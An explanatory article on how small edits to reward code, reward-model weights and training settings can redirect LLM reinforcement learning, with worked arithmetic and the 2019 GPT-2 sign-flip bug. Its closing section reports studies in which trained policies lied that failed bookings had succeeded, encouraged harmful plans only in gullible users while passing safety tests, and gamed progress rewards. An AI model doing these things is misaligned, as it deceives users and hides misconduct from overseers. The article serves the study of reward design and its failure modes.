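# How small changes to reward models, graders and environment code alter AI training, and whether review catches them

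## Where reward code sits in a training run

In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule gives a number to each attempt a computer program makes at a task, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more common. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and, in most cases, to imitate example answers. This late stage is called post-training, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks as a standard part of it.

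Engineers write the scoring rule, edit it and store it in a repository like any other code. An error in it may not stop the run, and the score can climb while the model learns something its developers did not want. Software teams usually guard against errors with code review, in which a colleague reads the changed lines before they take effect. It is unclear how well this works for reward code, because what matters is how the model behaves after thousands of training updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a well-known case of a model learning unwanted behavior, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back within days because the model flattered its users.

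### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the policy. A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy makes several attempts at each prompt, choosing words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each attempt, from the prompt to the final output, is called a rollout. A rollout may be a paragraph of text or a long session in which the policy runs commands and edits files.

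The reward function, which is the code that turns a rollout into a single number, then scores every rollout. The training software compares rollouts of the same prompt with one another, and the result of that comparison is each rollout's advantage. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the formula it used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of its group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

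Mehta and Chen subtract the mean and leave out the division. In either version, the update makes the words of a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The update changes the policy's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the network) slightly, and the next step starts from the updated policy.

Each rollout's reward is compared with the others in its group, so a high reward does not guarantee reinforcement. Training makes a rollout that scores 0.9 less likely if the others all score 1.0. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no information about what to do differently. Mehta and Chen drop such groups, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents a widely used training program that logs how common they are.

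Training repeats this step many times. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored rollouts. A much smaller experiment in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) still produced 640,000 rollouts and 40,000 weight updates in 500 steps. Nobody reads that much text, so nearly all rollouts get no evaluation beyond the reward function's score.

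A model's behavior can change quickly in response to its reward. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) documents a run in which a small open model earned +1 for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem and −1 otherwise. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps. As the run went on, the share of rollouts without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%, and the median rollout grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The reward function had no term for length, so the rollouts presumably grew because longer working led to correct answers more often.

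### The four artifacts behind the score

A rollout's reward can depend on four artifacts: a reward model, a grader, an environment and a run configuration. Not every run uses all four, and they often share files.

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how good a response is. Researchers train it on comparisons or ratings and use it mostly where no program can check the answer, as with helpfulness or tone. DeepSeek built one by adding an output that produces a single number to its language model's architecture, then training it on 66,000 pairs of responses labeled by another language model. The finished file contains learned weights, with no rules that a person could read. Reward models tend to change less often than the surrounding code because retraining is expensive. DeepSeek-R1 gives that expense and the risk of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the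 task was meant to require, as reasons for keeping reward models out of its reasoning runs.

A grader is anything that scores an output against a task. It can be a few lines of code that compare two answers, a suite of software tests, or a language model that applies a rubric of written criteria. Mehta and Chen train on five datasets, all from the data vendor Surge AI, that cover this range. In the software engineering tasks, a rollout earns its reward only if every hidden test passes. In the chart-reading tasks, a judge model compares the answer with an expert's, and a hedged reply that offers two values scores zero. In other tasks, a judge model marks each criterion of an expert-written rubric as met or not met.

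Subject experts often write a rubric for each task, although language models now do some of this work. In the pipeline of *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), people set the general principles and the reward rules, and a model writes the rubric for each query. Graders change often while a task is under development. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, quote a startup founder who needs "many many iterations" to make a grader resistant to reward hacking. Some of these choices are very small. The judge model behind *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) gave one of three verdicts when grading research reports, either satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle verdict often disagreed with expert preferences, so the developers switched to a two-valued reward and report that training then converged faster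 on the behavior experts wanted.

The environment is the code that supplies the task, the prompt, the tools and the sandbox (an isolated computer for the policy to work in). It also determines which parts of a rollout reach the grader. Mehta and Chen's judges, for instance, receive only the final visible answer or the final state of the sandbox, not the policy's reasoning. One of their environments simulates a company with mail, chat, calendar and ticket services. Barber and Denain found that specialist startups, data vendors, in-house teams at the laboratories and makers of commercial software all build environments, typically for $200 to $2,000 per task. Models build some too. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), an automated process generated, repaired and checked environments until 100 passed. New environments therefore arrive in large batches. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA,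 describes a single training stage that covers terminal use, office work, search, mathematics, safety, chat and several other areas.

Terminology varies between companies, and the grader usually comes in the same package as the environment. The guide to Verifiers, an open-source library from the company Prime Intellect, includes a complete environment in one short file. The file loads a set of math problems, sets the instruction to the policy, extracts the answer, checks it, adds a reward for correct formatting, and gives the two rewards weights of 1.0 and 0.2. According to the guide, developers commonly go on to adjust the instruction, refine the code that extracts the answer, and add reward functions. Each of these edits can change which rollouts score well.

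The run configuration is the settings file of a training run. It specifies the starting model, the environments, the number of rollouts per prompt, the maximum length, the size of the updates and often the weights of the reward signals. It also sets the KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. The researcher who launches the run usually writes this file, and normally writes a new version for each run. The file can be very short. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reproduces DeepSeek's R1-Zero setup with little more than 16 rollouts per prompt, a maximum length, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a list of two reward functions.

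Settings can also change in the middle of a run. DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length at step 8,200, and both performance and response length jumped. Changing one number can therefore alter a model's behavior even when, as here, the reward function stays the same.

Not every setting appears in the configuration file. Prime Intellect's training framework, *PRIME-RL*, also accepts settings from the command line and from environment variables. Omitting a setting can affect training too, because the default then applies. Hugging Face's trainer, for example, leaves the KL penalty off unless the user turns it on.

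### An example reward function

The following function is an invented example, simpler than most production code. It scores answers to questions that have one correct result but also require a clear explanation.

```python
W_RUBRIC = 0.5
W_FORMAT = 0.1

def reward(task, rollout):
    text = rollout.final_message
    answer = text.split("Answer:")[-1].strip()
    # correctness check: compare with the stored answer
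    correct = 1.0 if answer == task.expected else 0.0
    # rubric score: share of criteria that the judge model marks as met
    marks = judge(task.prompt, text, task.rubric)
    rubric = sum(marks) / len(marks)
    # format bonus: the message has exactly one answer label
    formatted = 1.0 if text.count("Answer:") == 1 else 0.0
    return correct + W_RUBRIC * rubric + W_FORMAT * formatted
```

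The environment supplies `task` and `rollout`. One grader is the comparison with `task.expected`. Another is `judge`, which sends the rubric to a language model and gets back a 1 or a 0 for each criterion. The two weights at the top could just as well be set in the run configuration. If the run had a reward model, the last line would have one more term.

Published reward functions tend to be weighted sums of several scores. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents on a reward that weights a rubric score at 0.5, format and citation scores at 0.2 each, and a search score at 0.1. *WebCoder* (2026), which trains a model to build web pages, weights a set of automatic checks at 0.6 and a judge model's score at 0.4, and sets the total to zero if the page fails to build or display.

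For two of their datasets, Mehta and Chen calculate the reward as (c + w·a) / (1 + w), where c is the share of rubric criteria that the rollout meets, a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise, and w is 0.5. A rollout that meets nine criteria out of ten earns 0.6, and one that meets all ten earns 1.0. Meeting the last criterion therefore adds 0.4, six times as much as meeting each of the first nine. For the dataset of writing requests with many constraints, Mehta and Chen report that most of the difference in reward between rollouts of the same prompt comes from the bonus for meeting every criterion.

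Suppose someone changes 0.5 to 5.0 in the first line of the invented function. The table shows four rollouts of one prompt whose rubric has four criteria. The advantage here is the reward minus the group mean.

| Rollout | Answer | Criteria met | Answer label | Reward at 0.5 | Advantage at 0.5 | Reward at 5.0 | Advantage at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 2 of 4 | yes | 1.35 | +0.40 | 3.60 | −0.73 |
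| B | correct | 4 of 4 | yes | 1.60 | +0.65 | 6.10 | +1.78 |
| C | wrong | 4 of 4 | yes | 0.60 | −0.35 | 5.10 | +0.78 |
| D | wrong | 2 of 4 | no | 0.25 | −0.70 | 2.50 | −1.83 |

Training with the original weight reinforces the two correct answers. The edited weight causes training to reinforce C, which is wrong but well presented, and discourage A, which is correct but thinly explained. For these four rollouts, the signs for A and C have both flipped once the weight passes about 2.1. The code still runs, and the average reward goes up.

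The claim to be tested, which generalizes this example, is that a few changed lines in reward code can redirect a whole training run. The arithmetic shows only that single updates can reverse direction. Experiments are needed to show whether the finished model's behavior changes too, and that depends at least on whether training can reach the new behavior from the starting model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. When the reward gave partial credit for coming close, training could instill even behavior that the starting model almost never showed. A changed line can therefore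 steer a run toward things the model already does occasionally, or toward things it can approach in small rewarded steps. Language models already produce flattery and confident wrong answers, so training can easily reinforce both.

### Diff size, behavior change and visibility

Reviewers see a code change as a diff, the list of lines added and removed. The length of a diff doesn't determine how much it changes behavior, and neither one determines how easily a reader can see that change in the diff. A short diff can cause a large change in behavior that a reviewer could miss.

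If a programmer renames every variable in the example and splits the function across three files, the diff is long but the rewards don't change. A short diff can be just as harmless. Once every rollout carries exactly one answer label, raising `W_FORMAT` from 0.1 to 1.0 adds 0.9 to each reward and to the group mean, so no advantage changes. The edit to `W_RUBRIC` is equally short but reverses the updates for two of the four rollouts. A reviewer can't tell from the diff alone which of the two weight edits matters, because that depends on the policy's rollouts at that point in the run.

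Seeing a reward change in the diff is also different from seeing its effect in the model's output. A reward signal for one optional ChatGPT personality favored metaphors about goblins and other creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit "crept in subtly" and became hard to miss only over several generations of models.

Notation can make a change even harder to see. The *Reward Model* page in the documentation for SWIFT, another training framework, shows a launch command with one format check, two reward models and the weights "0.1 1 1". The weights apply by position, with reward functions before reward models, so a reader has to know that order to see that 0.1 belongs to the format check.

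Changes to reward models are the hardest to review. Replacing a reward model swaps one file of billions of numbers for another, and no review tool can display the difference in a form a person could assess. If the new model has a new name, the reviewer sees one changed name in a settings file. If it overwrites the old file and keeps its name, the training code's repository may show no diff at all.

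## How a small change in score becomes a large change in behavior

In the invented example, changing one weight reversed the direction of individual updates. A run has thousands of updates, and common training methods can magnify a small difference in reward. If the KL penalty is weak, that difference can become a very large difference in probability. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can give a tiny bonus almost as much influence as a correct answer.

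### The best policy under a KL penalty

Many runs maximize the average reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt, the quantity is:

objective = average of r(y) − β × KL(p, p₀)

Here y is a response, r(y) is its reward, p is the policy in training and p₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence, KL(p, p₀), is the average of log(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly moving away from the starting model is penalized.

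The policy that maximizes this objective, written q, has a simple form:

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) ÷ Z

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability, p₀(y), by an exponential of its reward, exp(r(y) / β). Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof line by line. First, take β outside, which turns the objective into β times the average of r(y)/β − log(p(y) / p₀(y)). Combining the two terms gives the logarithm of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ p(y). By the definition of q, the product p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) equals Z × q(y), so the objective becomes:

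objective = β × log Z − β × KL(p, q)

Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the starting model, the rewards and β. The second term is zero when p equals q and lowers the objective otherwise, so q is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic checker.

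Z cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, which equals their starting ratio times exp(difference in reward / β). Suppose 5% of a model's responses to some prompt flatter the user, flattering and plain responses earn the same reward, and β is 0.1. Adding a bonus of 0.3 for flattery multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(3), or about 20. The odds rise from 5:95, or about 0.053, to about 1.06, so about 51% of responses now flatter the user.

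The table shows the share of flattering responses at the optimum for other bonuses and other values of β, always starting from 5%.

| Bonus for flattery | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 12.5% | 59.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 6.6% | 51.4% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Values in the middle of this range are realistic. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarize text with β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They scaled their reward model so that its scores on the starting model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1, which makes a bonus of 0.3 less than a third of the ordinary spread between responses. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues,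 2026), a run with β at 0.001 "effectively" has a single solution.

The starting probability matters as much as the bonus. If the starting model flatters the user in one response in 1,000, the same bonus of 0.3 at β = 0.1 raises that share to only about 2%. A response that the starting model never gives still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the formula to users who hold a false belief. At the optimum, agreement with the user becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. When the penalty is strong, the kind of response with the higher average reward becomes more common. When it is weak, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can be enough to make agreement more common. The rate of agreement barely changes on prompts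 where the starting model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more responses made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others. This supports the predicted direction, although the experiment only selected among finished responses and did not retrain the model. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that prevents the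 increase in sycophancy, which is a penalty on agreement. In the invented example, that penalty is 0.3, the same size as the bonus.

### Why real runs end up elsewhere

The formula describes the best policy, which training reaches if it continues long enough and the network can represent it. Ziegler and colleagues checked how close their training came to this optimum for a reward function they knew exactly. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, the number in their main experiments, the policy still had a "significant gap from optimality", which more training largely closed. A run that stops early may therefore end well short of the 51% in the example.

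A neural network cannot adjust each response separately, so it may not be able to reach the exact optimum. When it can't, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, a weak penalty drives training toward policies that repeat a few rewarded outputs.

Some runs have no KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is common when a rule-based checker supplies the reward. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, so developers use the penalty to keep the policy close to such text. A rule-based checker does not have this problem, and dropping the penalty saves memory and computation. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to use tools in mathematics, also omits the penalty.

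Without the penalty, training has no point where reward and closeness to the starting model balance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyzes an idealized learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. The push on each outcome is its probability times its advantage, so an outcome that becomes more likely receives a larger push, and the policy eventually concentrates on very few outcomes. In one experiment on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, a policy trained with GRPO (the method behind DeepSeek's advantage formula) put most of its probability on one region.

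In this idealized setting, a flattery bonus of any size would eventually make flattering responses dominate if nothing else distinguished the responses, and the size of the bonus would affect how soon. The change starts slowly, since the training pressure toward flattery is about five times as strong when half of the responses flatter as when 5% do. Stopping the run early can therefore partly substitute for a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice, adding an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance.

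Small errors in the reward can also have almost no effect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model with one prompt, that a wrong reward has a negligible effect over a limited run if the starting policy rarely produces the outputs that receive it. An error is also usually harmless if the mistaken reward is still below the policy's initial average. Suppose the average reward is 0.7 and wrong answers earn 0. A bonus of 0.3 for wrong answers that contain flattery leaves them well below average, so training still discourages them. The same bonus for correct answers that contain flattery, which already score above average, would make flattery more common.

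### Dividing by the group's spread

In DeepSeek's formula, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The exponential formula assumes that the objective uses raw rewards, so its numbers do not carry over directly to GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies score changes in a different way, which depends on what else varies within the group.

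Suppose eight responses to one prompt are all correct and earn 1.00, and two of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for some minor feature. The mean is 1.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.0043. The two responses with the bonus have an advantage of +1.73, and the other six have −0.58. A bonus of 0.1 or 10 would give the same advantages, because the bonus is the only source of variation and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size.

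Now suppose that four of the eight responses are wrong and earn 0, and that two of the four correct ones earn the bonus. The standard deviation is about 0.50, nearly all of it due to correctness. The bonus separates the correct responses that earn it from those that don't by only about 0.02.

| Group | Response | Reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 2 with the bonus | 1.01 | +1.73 | +0.0075 |
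| All correct | 6 without it | 1.00 | −0.58 | −0.0025 |
| Half wrong | 2 correct, with the bonus | 1.01 | +1.01 | +0.5075 |
| Half wrong | 2 correct, without it | 1.00 | +0.99 | +0.4975 |
| Half wrong | 4 wrong | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.5025 |

These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of responses, as in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). Some software divides by one less, which changes +1.73 to +1.62 and −0.58 to −0.54.

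GRPO code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which also limits the magnification. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of GRPO with this constant. If the constant is 0.0001, a bonus of 0.01 still gives an advantage of +1.69 in the all-correct group. A bonus of 0.0001 gives +0.52, and a bonus of one millionth gives less than +0.01.

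Bay and Yearick prove that when a group's rewards are all 1 or 0, the GRPO update equals a multiplier, the standard deviation of those rewards, times the contrast between the rewarded and unrewarded responses. Any two other values give the same advantages, so the result also covers a group in which only a 0.01 bonus varies. If two of eight responses get the bonus, the multiplier is 0.43, which is 87% of the 0.50 for a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

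Without the bonus, a group of eight correct answers would have no effect on training. Bay and Yearick calculate from the success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be entirely right or entirely wrong. If only some responses in such a group earn a minor bonus, that bonus could set the direction of the update. In an all-wrong group, training would then reinforce the wrong answers that earned the bonus. As a model improves, more of its groups become entirely correct, so a bonus that made little difference early in a run can have more influence later.

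Liu and colleagues object to GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 in an evenly split group. Their version, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The older leave-one-out method, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), RLOO gives the same advantages as Dr. GRPO up to a constant factor.

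Without the division, a small bonus produces only small advantages. In the table's last column, the advantages in the all-correct group are less than 0.01, and the group's update multiplier is about 133 times smaller than that of the half-wrong group. Leaving out the division therefore also protects Mehta and Chen's runs from amplifying small bonuses.

However, the division can help with hard prompts. In a simulated run with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Another variant, DAPO, keeps the division and discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. Such a filter, if applied to the total reward, would not remove the all-correct group in the table, because the bonus makes the group's standard deviation slightly larger than zero.

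### Large edits that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the best policy. In the exponential formula, it multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z. The number can differ between prompts, because each prompt has its own Z. Subtracting the group's mean reward also removes the added number. A programmer could subtract 50 from every score on a 0-to-1 scale without changing what the model learns.

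The effect of multiplying every reward by a positive number depends on the algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the best policy stays the same, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes. With a KL penalty, a fixed β and raw rewards, doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. In the flattery example, doubling raises the share of flattering responses at the optimum from 51% to 95.5%. In GRPO, doubling has no such effect, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which also doubles. The balance between reward and KL penalty stays the same too, because standard GRPO code adds the penalty to the loss separately from the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

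Even an edit that adds new rewards throughout a rollout can be harmless. Developers often want to reward progress because a policy learns slowly if it gets a score only at the end. But these rewards can distract the policy from the task. In one early experiment, a program being trained to ride a simulated bicycle toward a goal learned to ride in circles, repeatedly collecting the reward for progress. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a way to add such rewards safely, called potential-based shaping.

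The developer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives a number to every state of the task. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is:

extra reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1, as in Ziegler and colleagues' runs, the extra rewards over a rollout are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. The intermediate potentials cancel when these are added, leaving a total of Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the potential of the finished state is set to zero, the total is −Φ(first state), which is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so the ranking of rollouts does not change. If GRPO adds up all the rewards in a rollout before comparing it with its group, the advantages do not change either.

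A developer training a coding agent to make ten failing tests pass might add 0.1 to the reward each time a test goes from failing to passing. The agent could then break and repair the same test five times and earn an extra 0.5. If the added reward is instead the change in a potential, defined as the share of tests that pass, each break subtracts 0.1 and each repair adds it back, so the loop gains nothing. The guarantee applies to the loop's total, and single steps can still earn positive rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

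Code for potential-based reward shaping might run the tests after every action, store the results and calculate a reward at each step. The diff would be long, but the best policy would stay the same. If the programmer left out the line that sets the final potential to zero, however, each rollout would also earn the share of tests that passed at the end. This would change the training objective by giving partial credit for incomplete solutions.

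Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any added reward for moving between states that does not have this form may change which policy is best. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that such a reward is harmless, even if it is small.

### The 2019 sign flip

Rescaling rewards is safe only if the multiplier is positive. Multiplying every reward by −1 keeps the gaps between responses' scores the same but reverses their order, so training pushes the model toward the responses that originally scored lowest. OpenAI made this kind of error in 2019 while training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone.

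Ziegler and colleagues asked human labelers to pick the most positive and happy of four continuations, and to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative even if it expressed a positive attitude. They trained a reward model on the labelers' choices, then trained the policy on the reward model's score minus a KL penalty.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, a refactor during the project, meant to reorganize the code without changing what it did, introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, which is easy to recognize as a fault. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy trained toward negative sentiment while staying close to natural language.

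The published account does not include the code, so it is unclear how the two reversals combined. The reported outcome is what a reversed reward and a working KL penalty would produce, whereas reversing the sign of the whole training objective would have rewarded the policy for moving away from the starting model. With the reward reversed and the penalty working, the exponential formula multiplies the probability of each continuation by exp(−r/β), so the continuations that the reward model scores lowest gain the most.

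Labelers had given very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that letting any labeler halt the training, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any assembly-line worker stop production, could have prevented the incident. This implies that labelers saw the explicit text during training but had no way to stop the run.

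## Reward models and the weights that combine them

The 2019 bug reversed the ranking of every continuation, and the output was obviously wrong. Changing the weights that combine reward models can reverse the ranking of only some responses. Which ones depends on the reward models' scores, which come from data about what people prefer.

### From comparisons to scores

To train a reward model, developers usually show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, relates those choices to scores:

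P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B. Equal scores predict that each response is chosen half the time. A gap of 0.5 predicts that the higher-scoring response is chosen 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.

A reward model's score usually comes from a small layer added to a language model, as in DeepSeek's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual loss for each labeled pair as −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is large when the rejected response has the higher score. Training on many pairs makes the scores agree more often with the labelers' choices. Developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

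The formula does not include people's reasons for their choices. If labelers pick a flattering reply over a plain one 60% of the time, the fitted gap in reward is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, that gap would raise the share of flattering responses at the optimum from 5% to 75%.

Even when labelers mostly choose agreement, however, the reward model may not score it higher on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that a reward model that can match the labelers' choices exactly gives agreement a higher average score only if the average log-odds of choosing it over correction is positive. Suppose labelers choose agreement 55% of the time in nine-tenths of the possible pairings and 10% of the time in the rest. The log-odds are +0.20 and −2.20, with a weighted average of −0.04, so correction scores slightly higher on average even though labelers favor agreement in most pairings.

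Real labelers favor agreement only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model grader to measure how far responses in three public datasets validated the user's claims. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, labelers preferred the response that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right.

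The averages combine results that differ widely. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. How highly a reward model scores flattery may therefore depend on who labeled the data and what instructions they had. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined only the labels and did not train reward models on them.

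Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, because someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer a reply that agrees with it. Nobody has tested this directly. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings are a risky source of reward, because they always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Adding signals together

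With several signals, the total reward is usually a weighted sum, as in the published reward functions described earlier:

total reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

Consider an invented run with two signals. The main reward model scores a flattering response 0.5 lower than a plain one. A second model, trained on user feedback, scores it 0.8 higher. The main signal has a weight of 1, and someone edits the weight of the other:

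```diff
- W_FEEDBACK = 0.5
+ W_FEEDBACK = 0.7
```

| Feedback weight | Main signal | Weighted feedback signal | Flattery's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.625 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.50 | +0.56 | +0.06 |

Editing one number gives flattering responses a higher reward than non-flattering ones, when previously their reward was lower. With the earlier values of β = 0.1 and 5% flattery at the start, the edit raises the share of flattering responses at the optimum from 1.9% to 8.8%. Under GRPO, the small size of the reward difference would not matter in groups whose responses differ only in whether they flatter.

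The tipping point varies across real prompts. It equals the main signal's deduction divided by the feedback signal's bonus, which in this example is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 reverses the preference only on prompts whose tipping point lies between those two numbers. On all other prompts, it changes the size of the score gap but not which response scores higher. The same edit could therefore redirect one training run and barely affect another.

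The preference can also reverse while the weight stays at 0.5. If developers retrain the feedback model and its score gaps grow by 40%, the bonus for flattery rises from 0.8 to 1.12. At a weight of 0.5, it contributes 0.56 to the combined reward, the same as after the edit.

The effect of the weights also depends on the training algorithm. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO loses information when it normalizes a sum of rewards. With two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, if one rollout fails both checks, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. Their alternative computes a separate advantage for each reward, then applies the weights to those advantages. In the invented case, for responses that differ only in flattery, this makes the deduction and the bonus equally large before weighting. Training then discourages flattery at any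 feedback weight below 1, so raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 no longer reverses the outcome.

Weights can also have less effect than developers intend. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that if one objective is much easier than another, the policy often maximizes the easy one almost regardless of the weights. Their experiments favored a design in which the easy reward counts only if the harder one passes a threshold. In the invented case, this design would count user feedback only for responses that score well enough on the main signal.

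### Training on user approval

The arithmetic assumes that a user-feedback signal rewards flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a policy learns when trained on such a signal alone. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and predict their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round, they trained the policy on the highly and poorly rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new policy.

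Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the policy used a booking tool that failed with an error the simulated users could not see. Users tended to give honest reports of the failure low ratings, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage violence, theft or drug use in users who wanted that encouragement. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

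In most of these tests, every simulated user rewarded the bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding it, and gave those users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage these users' harmful plans while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's.

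Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training set, though it made the policies look better on safety tests. Removing conversations that a judge model considered harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning their choice of destination.

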